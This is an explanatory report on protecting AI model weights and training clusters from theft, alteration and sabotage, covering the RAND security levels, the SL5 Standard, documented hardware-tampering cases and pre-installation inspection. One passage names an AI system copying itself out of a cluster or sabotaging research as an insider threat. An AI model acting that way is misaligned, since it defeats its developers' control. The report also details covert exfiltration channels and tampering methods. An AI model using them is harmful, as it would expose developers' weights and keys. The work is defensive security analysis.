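# Securing AI Training Clusters Against Hardware Tampering and Network Intrusion

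## What a training cluster is made of and who might attack it

A training cluster is a building-sized computer for making AI models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run many thousands of chips together for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers inside a model (its weights) until it predicts its training data well. The finished weights are stored in a set of files. Someone with access to those files can copy them to run the model or edit them to change it.

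Model weights are worth stealing. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by a large international group of experts. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, points out that a thief avoids most of that cost, because running a stolen copy doesn't require the data, computing power and know-how needed to reproduce the weights. It takes some hardware and a description of the model's architecture, which an attacker might work out from the weights themselves.

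Accelerators are the chips that do the arithmetic. They are either GPUs, mostly from Nvidia, or Google's TPUs. Each accelerator sits in a server with a host, an ordinary processor with its own memory and operating system, which loads data and starts programs. The server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that runs even when the server is off and lets operators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. Network cards connect the server to cables, and switches pass traffic between cables. Nearly all of these parts run firmware, low-level software stored in the device, which starts before the operating system and is mostly invisible to it.

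Training a large model takes many chips because no single chip can hold the whole model. At two bytes each, a trillion weights (a round number, since developers rarely publish the real one) fill 2 terabytes. Training needs more memory because a common recipe also stores corrections and running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes. An accelerator with 192 gigabytes of memory holds about one eightieth of this. The model is therefore split across chips, which have to exchange numbers constantly.

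### Keys, hashes and signatures

Most of the protections in a cluster rely on a few cryptographic tools. Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to scramble and unscramble data. It is fast, and the standard method, AES-GCM, also attaches a short tag to each message so the receiver can detect any change made in transit. However, both ends need the key beforehand.

Public-key cryptography solves that problem with a pair of keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. Two machines with no shared secret can use these pairs to agree on a new symmetric key, even if an eavesdropper records all their traffic. Public-key operations are slow, so systems use them to open a connection and then switch to symmetric encryption for most of the data.

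A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file flips about half the bits of the fingerprint. Nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an operator who records the hash of some firmware can check later whether the firmware has changed. A digital signature also shows who signed the file. The owner of a private key signs the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the owner signed that exact file. A signed file can still be unsafe, because a manufacturer can sign firmware that has a vulnerability, and a thief who gets the private key can sign anything.

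When each program in a startup sequence checks the next, the first program has nothing before it to check it. The sequence therefore begins with a root of trust, which is a small piece of code and a key, or the hash of a key, that the manufacturer fixes into the chip. At power-up, the root checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. These checks can expose changes to later software, but they can't expose a flawed or malicious root.

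Encrypting two terabytes of weights still leaves a 32-byte key that must be kept secret. The weights are then only as safe as that key, and their security at each place they pass through depends heavily on who can use it.

### Following the weights through a training step

Operators publish little about their training clusters and settings differ from one to another, so what follows is common practice, with exceptions.

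A run starts (or restarts after a crash) from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and running averages on a storage system of many drives. Operators normally encrypt these drives. RAND placed best-effort encryption of the weights in the lowest of its five security levels and a dedicated key-management system in the second. Disk encryption protects the data if a technician steals a drive, but not against a person or program with permission to read the file, because the storage system decrypts the data for every authorised request, including one from an intruder with an administrator's password. Stray copies are another problem. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) remarked that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

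The checkpoint usually passes from storage through host memory, where it is normally readable. Some server processors encrypt everything they write to the memory chips, which stops someone who removes the chips from reading the data. In ordinary use, though, the operating system can still read the data unencrypted, and so can anyone who controls the operating system. Network cards and accelerators can also read host memory directly when the host's settings allow it, and on many servers an attacker who has taken over the management controller can change those settings.

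The host then copies a slice of the model into each accelerator's memory. The accelerators run a batch of training data through the model, measure the error, and work backwards to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment for each weight. The weights are unencrypted during this step because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for training. Unless the operator turns on protections known as confidential computing, the host can read this memory, which again gives the host's administrators access to the weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that commercial versions of confidential computing leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

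A single layer of the model may be split across eight or more accelerators, which exchange partial results many times in each training step. This traffic travels over the scale-up network, the very fast links inside a server or rack, such as Nvidia's NVLink. It is normally unencrypted. An attacker needs physical access to the rack or control of the switch chips to read it, so the people with an opportunity are mainly technicians and those who made or delivered the equipment.

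Meanwhile, other groups of accelerators process other batches. At the end of the step, all the groups average their gradients so that each applies the same update to the weights. They exchange the gradients over the scale-out network, the InfiniBand or Ethernet that connects servers and racks across a site. In one widespread design, servers also use this network to fetch slices of the weights from each other just before using them. Operators normally leave the traffic unencrypted for speed. More people can get access to it than to the links inside a rack: anyone who administers a switch, has taken over a network card, or can splice a device into a cable in the data hall.

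Gradients deserve some protection of their own. In simplified form, each step computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, u_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$, $u_t$ for the correction computed from the averaged gradients, and $\eta$ for the step size. Someone with one old checkpoint and a complete record of the corrections since then could repeat the subtractions and land close to the current weights. In practice that means recording something like 2 terabytes per step for the trillion-weight model, so the checkpoint is the better target by a long way.

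If the run spreads over several sites, gradients or accumulated weight changes also cross an inter-site link. Large operators generally encrypt these links because the fibre runs over land they don't control and often belongs to a telecoms company. Construction crews, the telecoms company's staff and foreign intelligence services can all reach it somewhere along the route. The accelerators also save a new checkpoint periodically, which sends the weights back along the whole path in reverse.

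Encryption is thus most common on the drives and between buildings, and least common where the weights are in use. Specialists see this as a gap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. In its ranking by importance, a national strategy for deterring states from theft and sabotage came first, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

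### What an attacker might want

Theft of the model's weights gets most of the attention. A thief can use the model without the developer's monitoring and, as Thiergart noted, can remove its safety training. But the thief has to move terabytes of data out of the data center, and RAND said the size of frontier models helps defenders.

An attacker can imitate a model without stealing its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillers get these answers through the same access that paying customers use, so controls on hardware or cabling will not stop them.

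An attacker may prefer to alter the weights. One well-documented case comes from a system that served a model to customers, not from a training run. For a little over two days in November 2026, an intruder replaced a model at the AI computing company Prime Intellect with a publicly available copy that somebody had modified to remove its refusals. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) gives the company's test results from before and after the swap. Refusals fell from 98 to 1 on a set of 100 harmful requests, from 304 to 2 on a set of 313, and from 198 to none on a set of 240. Scores on two tests of ability didn't change.

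So an operator who watched only the quality of the answers would have noticed nothing. Comparing the hash of the loaded weights with the hash of the approved file would have revealed the swap, unless the intruder had also compromised the comparison. This check is harder to apply during training, because the weights are supposed to change at every step and there is no approved file to compare them with. An operator can still hash each checkpoint when saving it and again when loading it, which catches tampering in storage but not in memory. Altering weights also requires very little data to leave the cluster, so monitoring outgoing traffic may not help.

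An attacker may instead want the training to fail. Thiergart thinks the incentive for this will grow. If two countries are equally advanced in AI, and AI systems do much of the research that produces the next AI systems, a few weeks of sabotage might put the victim permanently behind. The sabotage could be subtle, slightly reducing performance and wasting computing time for months before anyone suspects an attack. The argument depends heavily on how long recovery would take, which Thiergart concedes nobody knows. But a weaker incentive already exists, because an idle cluster costs its owner a great deal of money.

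### Ways in

Altered equipment is hardware or firmware that someone changed before it went into service. The attacker needs access to a factory, a supplier or a shipment. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND follow-up study on protecting research ideas instead of weights, asked experts to rate many kinds of attack. The experts considered tampering with the hardware supply chain much harder for low-budget attackers than tampering with software, which almost anyone can attempt because AI developers build on so much open-source code.

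Technicians, contractors, and burglars who get past the guards can all gain physical access to a working data centre. Their tools can be cheap. RAND mentioned a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Attackers can break in over a network without being physically present, and can now do so with little human labour. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public library of AI models, found an intruder in part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire attack. The system gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models.

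Insiders already have access that outside attackers must gain. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. In future, insiders may include the models themselves. Thiergart and colleagues count an AI system that tries to copy itself out of the cluster, or to sabotage research, as a separate kind of insider threat.

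Real operations mix these routes. For example, a bribed technician might plug in a cable that opens a path into the network, and the attackers then log in with a stolen password. As RAND stressed, strong defences on one route don't make up for weak ones on another.

### Five attackers, five security levels

The vocabulary that companies and officials now use for all this comes from the same 2024 study. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, among them national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors. A vector is a single technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. The authors sorted them into nine categories, of which unauthorised physical access is the largest, with seven vectors that run from planting a portable device to armed break-in and military takeover. Before listing the vectors they had defined five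 "operational capacities", which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint:

| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicate, disgruntled employee |
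| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operation by a leading state agency |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | A top state's highest-priority operation |

Insiders share a row with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures differ.

Experts scored the feasibility of each vector for each capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores refer to a single operation against an average technology company with basic defences. Repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. For example, ten independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weaker capacities and higher for the state-level ones. A company that has prepared only for criminals may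 have no defence against those eight.

Each capacity has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, made up of a set of measures. Roughly speaking, a measure against an attack belongs in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that attack. The number of independent layers of defence grows from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The claims of protection are more tentative at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and whether it is now achievable is still disputed. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. This was one well-placed person's impression, since companies don't publish this information.

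The interviewed experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some held that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Those views can't both be right, and outsiders have little evidence for choosing between them. The study also dealt only with theft, so an organisation that meets one of its levels has defences against people who copy weights, but not necessarily against people who alter them or halt the training.

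### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that started in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into something a company could build. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, its draft requirements for AI data centres. The draft was written by Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a sixth person who gives only the name Guy. They thank senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others, but say this doesn't imply endorsement.

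The document, labelled a preliminary draft, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It sets out what to add or change and leaves most ordinary measures to the catalogue. This first version focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, hardware purchases and specialised staff. The hope is that by 2028 or 2029 a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

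Thiergart and colleagues take their attacker from the bottom row of the table. It has the equivalent of about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and state infrastructure and access that took decades to build. RAND put the US Defense Department's 2020 budget for cyber operations at at least $3.7 billion. A $1 billion operation would use more than a quarter of that $3.7 billion, though the spending would be spread over several years. Few governments could pay for such an operation, and none could do it often. The figures are a design requirement rather than a forecast, like the wind speed an engineer assumes when designing a bridge.

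The draft protects more than the 2024 study did. It covers alteration and disruption as well as theft, and it extends to research code and to the data that goes into and comes out of the models. It is intended for a developer that is close to fully automating its own AI research and whose best model is worth more used internally than sold. The draft lists misaligned AI as a threat but does not yet include measures specific to it.

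### Known thefts

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND did identify two leading models that had leaked permanently, though it considered one case debatable. One was a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 after the company had shared it with selected researchers, and the other was a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in early 2024.

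The lack of publicly known attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Many national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. Owners may also not notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

The closest thing to a confirmed theft happened at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. It suffered two breaches in October 2026. In November it disclosed that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same notice, explicitly lists unfinished model weights. The models belonged to customers, and no public information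 connects them to a frontier developer's flagship model. By early December 2026, no frontier developer had confirmed losing its flagship model.

The reports differ on which breach exposed the models. A Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal links them to the first breach, in which the intruders used stolen internal credentials. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) links the datasets and other AI-related data to the second, in which the attackers reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran an unauthorised job there. The group behind the first breach wanted money, and according to 杨 it sought access tokens for large models, which it could resell.

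## How hardware is altered before it is delivered

Many companies handle an AI server before the data centre switches it on. Intel's *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020) notes that some attacks work at only one stage of a chip's life, while others may work at any stage. The table covers a server's life from design to resale.

| Stage | What someone could change | Who has the chance | How far one change reaches |
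|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Circuits in the design files | Engineers, suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, makers of design software | Every chip of that model |
| Fabrication | The masks, which work like stencils for printing circuits on silicon | Foundry staff | Every chip printed with those masks |
| Packaging | An extra or substitute chip inside the sealed package | Packaging plant staff | One package, up to a production batch |
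| Board assembly | Components on the circuit board and its first firmware | Factory workers, component suppliers | One board, up to a production run |
| Server integration | Network cards, drives, cables, firmware settings | The server maker's staff and contractors | One server, up to a customer's whole order |
| Shipping | Anything within reach once the case is open | Freight and customs staff, intelligence services | The servers in one shipment |
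| Repair and resale | Replacement parts, returned or used machines | Repair shops, brokers, previous owners | One machine, up to a dealer's stock |

An attacker early in the supply chain reaches more machines but has less control over who receives them. A foundry engineer who alters a mask sends the same flaw to every buyer of the chip, and each copy is another chance for someone to find it. Someone who opens a crate at an airport can see from the label where it is going. Large AI orders weaken this trade-off because a factory may build an entire run of identical servers for one customer. An attacker on that assembly line could reach thousands of machines and know their destination.

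The number of machines an attacker needs to alter depends on the aim. A trojan in one accelerator would expose only that chip's slice of the model, but a device between the storage system and the servers could expose the whole checkpoint. One altered machine might be enough for sabotage, because gradient averaging spreads its errors to the other machines unless software detects them.

Some of these changes are cheap. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer, estimated that hiding an implant inside a chip's package would cost in the low tens of thousands of dollars if the chip is connected by fine wires, and in the middle hundreds of thousands if the package is no bigger than the chip itself. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) repeats these figures. Both sums fit within the $1 million budget that RAND assigned to a criminal syndicate, though getting the right person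 into the right factory is harder than covering the cost.

### The documented cases

The public evidence for tampering ranges from devices that researchers have taken apart to claims that nobody outside has been able to check.

NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), a leaked internal newsletter article, describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers and routers in transit and diverted them to a secret location. Staff opened the packages, installed "beacon implants" in the equipment, repacked it and sent it on to the buyer. The article includes photographs of the work. In one case, a beacon made contact after several months and gave the agency access to the network. Schneier (2019), in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, identified the equipment in one such operation as Cisco routers bound for the Syrian telephone company.

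The article is strong evidence that a state intercepts shipments, but weaker evidence that it adds components to boards, because the article doesn't specify whether the beacons were extra chips or altered firmware. Other leaked papers suggest that the NSA also worked with hardware. A classification guide published by The Intercept (2014) lists "hardware implant-enabling" among the activities of one programme for operations close to the target.

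Two European cases rest on second-hand information. According to US intelligence files described in The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, France's foreign intelligence service began delivering computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services in 2002, and by 2004 it could read everything on them. The files attribute this to a source with "indirect access". They also report that Germany's service had set up front companies by 2005 to get access to computer components. If both accounts are right, a buyer can't assume that the supplier had no part in any tampering.

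Court cases provide good evidence of counterfeiting. In May 2024 a US federal court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling huge quantities of counterfeit Cisco network equipment. Suppliers in China and Hong Kong had made older or discarded Cisco devices look like newer, more expensive models. They often added pirated software, and components that bypassed Cisco's authenticity checks. Some of the equipment ended up in hospitals, schools and the US military.

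The charges against Aksoy concerned fraud and counterfeit goods, not espionage, but his customers had electronics of unknown origin in their networks for years. Margin Research considers cheap counterfeits and recycled parts the most likely supply chain problem, and adds that the skills and tools for faking chips also lower the cost of implants. Osborne (2026) reported in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeit chips were still slipping into global distribution.

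The most thoroughly examined implants of 2026 came from a much smaller device, a cryptocurrency wallet. Ledger, a French company, makes wallets that keep a customer's secret keys on a dedicated security chip. *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (Grand, 2026) describes the teardown of a tampered one. Somebody had fitted a smaller battery to make room for a microcontroller, a mobile-phone modem, an embedded SIM and a hand-wound antenna. The implant intercepted the signals travelling from the security chip to the screen and identified letters by their shapes. It then used the phone network to send out the owner's recovery phrase, which anyone can use to empty the wallet from anywhere.

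Grand warned Ledger in March. Zetter (2026) reports in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* that in October thieves emptied about 315 accounts linked to wallets from one reseller, taking roughly $102 million. The earlier implants had come from unauthorised online sellers, but Ledger had authorised this reseller. Ledger suggested that authorised resellers might have bought stock from illegitimate sources or resold returned devices. A customer in Germany found implants in two wallets from a large electronics chain and suspects a compromise further up the supply chain, but Ledger hasn't confirmed this.

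Zorz (2026) reported in *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* that one buyer's wallet arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's own authenticity check. It passed because the security chip was real and the implant sat next to it. A server has far more room for an extra board than a wallet does, and a genuine security chip in a server would not rule out an implant either. Secrets are easier to get out of a wallet, however, because a wallet's secret is only 24 words long and a phone signal from a customer's home attracts no attention.

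Weaker evidence suggests that somebody has put electronics into AI servers on their way to buyers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments to catch smugglers, a story The Nation (Thailand) carried as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge described the tactic, and five others in the server trade said they knew of it. Two of the people in the trade said that a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers.

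The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* noted that the US government had not officially confirmed the practice. Dell said it was unaware of any such government initiative, and Nvidia said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products. A tracker that reports its location does far less than an implant that reads memory. But if the report is right, someone opened servers bound for AI customers and closed them again, which installing an implant in transit would also require.

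Smuggling gives more strangers the opportunity to tamper with hardware. In October 2026 Malaysian customs seized AI servers worth about $12.1 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport and linked them to a chip-smuggling syndicate, according to Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026). A buyer of smuggled servers can't know who has opened them. A developer that orders directly from the manufacturer avoids most of this risk, if its spare parts and repairs also come from the manufacturer.

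### The Supermicro story

The best-known allegation has the weakest public support. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that operatives of China's People's Liberation Army had secretly added tiny chips to Chinese-made server motherboards sold by the US company Supermicro. It said the servers went to more than 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous sources, including six current and former senior national security officials.

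The Intercept quotes Apple as saying there was "no truth" to the claim that it had found malicious chips, and Supermicro said neither its customers nor an outside audit had found any. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw no reason to doubt the companies. Two of Bloomberg's named sources said they were sceptical of its conclusions. Bloomberg stood by the story, citing more than 100 interviews.

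A review on DSHR's Blog (2018) found that experts agreed that attacks with hardware implants were feasible but that the report's published details couldn't be correct. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher in Berkeley, told The Intercept that an attack like the one described would have worked, although he had concluded that the report was false.

Eight years later, nobody has publicly examined one of the alleged chips, which counts heavily against the story. An interception aimed at a single Syrian buyer might leave nothing for outsiders to find, but implants spread across dozens of companies would have left many boards with people who had good reason to look, and Grand needed only a few wallets. The story might still be partly true, but it is much weaker evidence of what has happened to servers than the NSA's own newsletter.

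### Trojans inside the chip

A hardware trojan is part of the circuit itself, so it would be harder to see than a chip glued under a screen. There is no public case of a hardware trojan being used to steal a model, so the evidence comes from laboratory work.

Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, built one at Sorbonne University in Paris. Their target is a small wireless device that runs an AI model, such as a camera that recognises objects. The trojan copies the weights out of the device's memory and hides them in its ordinary Wi-Fi transmissions. Every Wi-Fi frame begins with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver lock on to the signal. The trojan weakens parts of this pattern very slightly to encode one byte. The normal receiver uses the pattern to synchronise and then throws it away, while an attacker with a modified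 receiver nearby reads the byte. The number of frames needed is

$$N_f = \frac{N_w \times p}{8B}$$

where $N_w$ stands for the number of weights, $p$ for the bits in each weight and $B$ for the bytes hidden in each frame, here one. A frame with its pauses and acknowledgement takes about 322 microseconds, which gives 3,105 bytes per second.

Radio noise corrupts some of the bits. With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million arrived wrong, and a single pass recovered every model at its original accuracy. At the weakest signal that still supports fast Wi-Fi, about 7 bits in 10,000 were wrong, and the accuracy of all but one model dropped sharply. The attacker can correct these errors by recording several passes and taking a majority vote on each bit. Three passes were enough for the larger version of LeNet-5, and nine were enough for every model.

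| Model | Size | Time with a strong signal | Time with a weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, compressed (reads digits) | 61 kB | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5 (reads digits) | 247 kB | 79 seconds | 4 minutes |
| YOLO11n (finds objects) | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes | Up to 8.4 hours |
| Gesture recogniser | 17.0 MB | 1.5 hours | Up to 14 hours |
| MobileNetV3-Large (classifies images) | 21.9 MB | 2 hours | Up to 18 hours |

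Barbaza and colleagues calculated the times from the channel's speed and measured the error rates between two radio boards. Adding the trojan raised the transmitting board's use of logic circuits by about 1 percent and didn't change the normal receiver's error rate. The board had no room for an AI accelerator, so they left it out and fed in the weights from outside. They convincingly demonstrated the hidden channel but not the tap on a working accelerator's memory, which a chip's designer or foundry could plausibly build.

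Such an attack would be much less practical in a data centre. At 3,105 bytes per second, sending two terabytes of weights would take about 20 years, and the weights would keep changing during training. AI servers normally have no Wi-Fi transmitter to hijack, and even if one did, the attacker would need to be within roughly 30 to 50 metres of it indoors. The Sorbonne trojan also assumes that the whole model is stored in one chip's memory.

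The principle of hiding stolen data in legitimate traffic does carry over. A network card running at its full 400 gigabits per second, with 4 kilobytes in each packet, could move two terabytes in about two days by hiding one byte per packet. This figure is only a calculation, and the packets would go to other machines in the same cluster, so the attacker would need a second compromised device to collect the bytes and a way to get them out of the building.

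A smaller secret, such as a cryptographic key, is a more realistic target. Barbaza and colleagues note that earlier hidden channels of this kind generally leaked keys. Sending a 32-byte key would take 32 frames, or about a hundredth of a second. An attacker who already had an encrypted copy of a checkpoint could then use the key to decrypt all of it.

Smith and Ingram (2025) warned in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that trojans in GPUs and TPUs can also corrupt a model. *FINN-Tro* (2026) reports an experiment with software that automatically turns a small neural network into a circuit design. The trojan was inserted while the software was generating code for the network's last layer. It counted operations and then shifted or swapped the final scores, either periodically or permanently. No check in the design process caught it, and on a small test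 board it lowered accuracy with almost no effect on speed. The weights did not change, so comparing their hash with the approved one would not have revealed the trojan.

The test board and its network are tiny compared with a training accelerator, and accelerator makers run many more checks. But a trojan may need to change very little to do serious damage. Osborne cites University of Toronto researchers who cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent by flipping one bit in a GPU's memory, using only software. That drop would be obvious within minutes. A saboteur who wanted to make training slightly worse for months would need a more careful design, which neither experiment tested.

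### Why not just steal a password?

Many security specialists doubt that attackers will bother with hardware implants. A stolen password costs little, works from another continent and leaves no hardware behind. An implant requires engineers, access to the equipment and a design that fits that exact model, and anyone who finds it can photograph it and look for the maker. Tony Sager, who used to hunt for software flaws at the NSA, told Krebs (2018) in an interview that attackers weigh risks too. Malicious firmware offers much of the same access without an added component. Like an implant, it survives when the owner erases the drive and reinstalls the operating system. The implant's advantage is that it can also survive the owner replacing the firmware.

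The known attacks fit the sceptics' view. Intruders in the first Fireworks AI breach used stolen credentials, and the July attack on Hugging Face needed no altered hardware either. But the public record is skewed towards attacks that people know how to find. In a secret 2009 assessment quoted by The Intercept, US intelligence agencies admitted that they lacked the access and technology to detect supply chain operations reliably. Trammell Hudson, who helped discover a family of firmware flaws in Apple laptops, was puzzled that so few firmware attacks had become public. He thought either the industry was bad at detecting them or attackers saved them, along with hardware implants, for a few chosen targets.

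Cost is a weak reason to doubt that a state would use a hardware implant. At Huang's higher estimate, an implant would take less than a thousandth of the budget of a $1 billion operation. A state could also combine altered hardware with malicious firmware. emptywheel's *Still Rattled*, a commentary on the Supermicro dispute, asked why a determined government that had both wouldn't use one as a backup for the other. It also argued that altered hardware is easier to confine to a single target, whereas malicious code can spread, as the Stuxnet worm did.

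How much a developer should worry about hardware tampering therefore depends on its other defences. An attacker who can still log in with an administrator's password has no reason to spend money on an implant. The 2009 assessment predicted that spies would turn to "resource-intensive tactics" such as supply chain tampering because classified networks were getting harder to enter. By 2012 an internal US intelligence wiki listed supply chain attacks first among the threats to computers with no connection to the internet. A developer that closes off its network and secures its accounts, as the SL5 Standard intends, gives the most capable attackers a reason to start by tampering with its hardware.

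## Inspecting hardware before installation

A new server holds no model weights or keys, so a developer that catches an altered one before installing it loses little but time. Inspection work starts well before delivery, because a buyer can compare a server with the factory's records only if the factory kept them. The following example traces one server with eight accelerators from purchase order to rack.

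### The purchase order

The NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) advises buyers to write their tests into the contract. The order should specify a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores its own secret keys. It should also require a platform certificate, which is a parts list digitally signed by the manufacturer. Any machine that fails the buyer's acceptance test should count as defective and be returned. Buyers need to request the TPM and the certificate explicitly, because the TPM is typically an add-on for servers and some manufacturers treat the certificate as optional.

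The SL5 Standard, a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, also covers suppliers. Under the draft, the developer should keep an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how critical their products are, and continuously reassess all of them against the same criteria. It should buy from lists of prequalified bidders and manufacturers, pass its security requirements down to subcontractors through contracts, and look into its suppliers' suppliers as far as the fifth party. For details, the draft nearly always refers to NIST SP 800-161, a US government guide to supply chain security aimed mainly at federal agencies.

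The draft calls for several sources of critical components where feasible, and for compensating protections where it isn't. Multiple sources are often not feasible for accelerators, since Nvidia makes most of them. Using two suppliers limits a compromised factory's reach to part of the cluster, but it also gives the attacker two factories to try. That trade is worthwhile against sabotage if half the cluster can keep working, but not against theft if a single altered machine in the right place can copy the whole checkpoint.

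Vetting can't rule out a dishonest employee, or a supplier that secretly helps its own government. The Ledger wallets involved in October's thefts came from an authorised reseller. The US government runs a Trusted Foundry programme for chips, but Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use it only when working on a government contract.

### The signed parts list

*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson et al., 2022) describes a prototype that the US standards agency NIST built with several manufacturers to check laptops and servers on arrival. Dell's part of the prototype illustrates how a platform certificate works.

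Factory software records the components of each finished Dell server. The server's management controller generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected hardware and uses it to sign a certificate request. Dell then signs a certificate containing the parts list, and the controller stores the certificate.

When the server arrives, the buyer runs a Dell program that works without a network connection. The program checks Dell's signature on the certificate and then sends the controller a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer. A correct answer shows that the certificate belongs to this server. The program then compares the components now in the machine with the certificate and reports anything missing or swapped. It also checks the serial number of a key built into the TPM against the certificate.

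Intel's customers enter a serial number on a website to download the list of parts, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise stores the list in the server. If a reseller adds memory, the parts no longer match the list, so the NSA wants contracts to require resellers to issue a "delta" certificate that records the change. A developer that repairs its own servers has to do the same, because otherwise every legitimate repair will look like tampering.

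To test the system, Diamond and colleagues simulated a swapped component by giving Intel's software the parts list of a different machine, and the check failed, as it should. When they changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine, their monitoring software raised an alert. But they describe the system as a prototype, and they did not test it against a real implant or run a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker.

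Such an implant might well get through, because the comparison depends on components identifying themselves electronically. A replacement network card with a new serial number will show up, but a counterfeit carrying the original's serial number may not, unless the part can also be checked with a cryptographic challenge, as the Seagate drives in the NIST project could. A chip that taps a wire has no serial number to report, so it will not appear at all. If someone altered a component before the factory recorded it, the certificate will list the altered part as genuine.

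Buyers of AI servers should also ask whether the list covers accelerators. In the NIST project, Intel's tool read components including the motherboard, processor, memory, drives, power supplies and keyboard, but Diamond and colleagues don't mention accelerators among them.

### Shipping, quarantine and acceptance tests

Numbered seals and location trackers make it harder to open a crate unnoticed, but the NSA's interceptions and the shrink-wrapped Ledger wallet show that tampered hardware can arrive in packaging that looks intact. Shipping records may be more useful for deciding which servers to inspect closely. The SL5 Standard's inspection control comes with a list of warning signs, including changes in packaging, factory location or seller.

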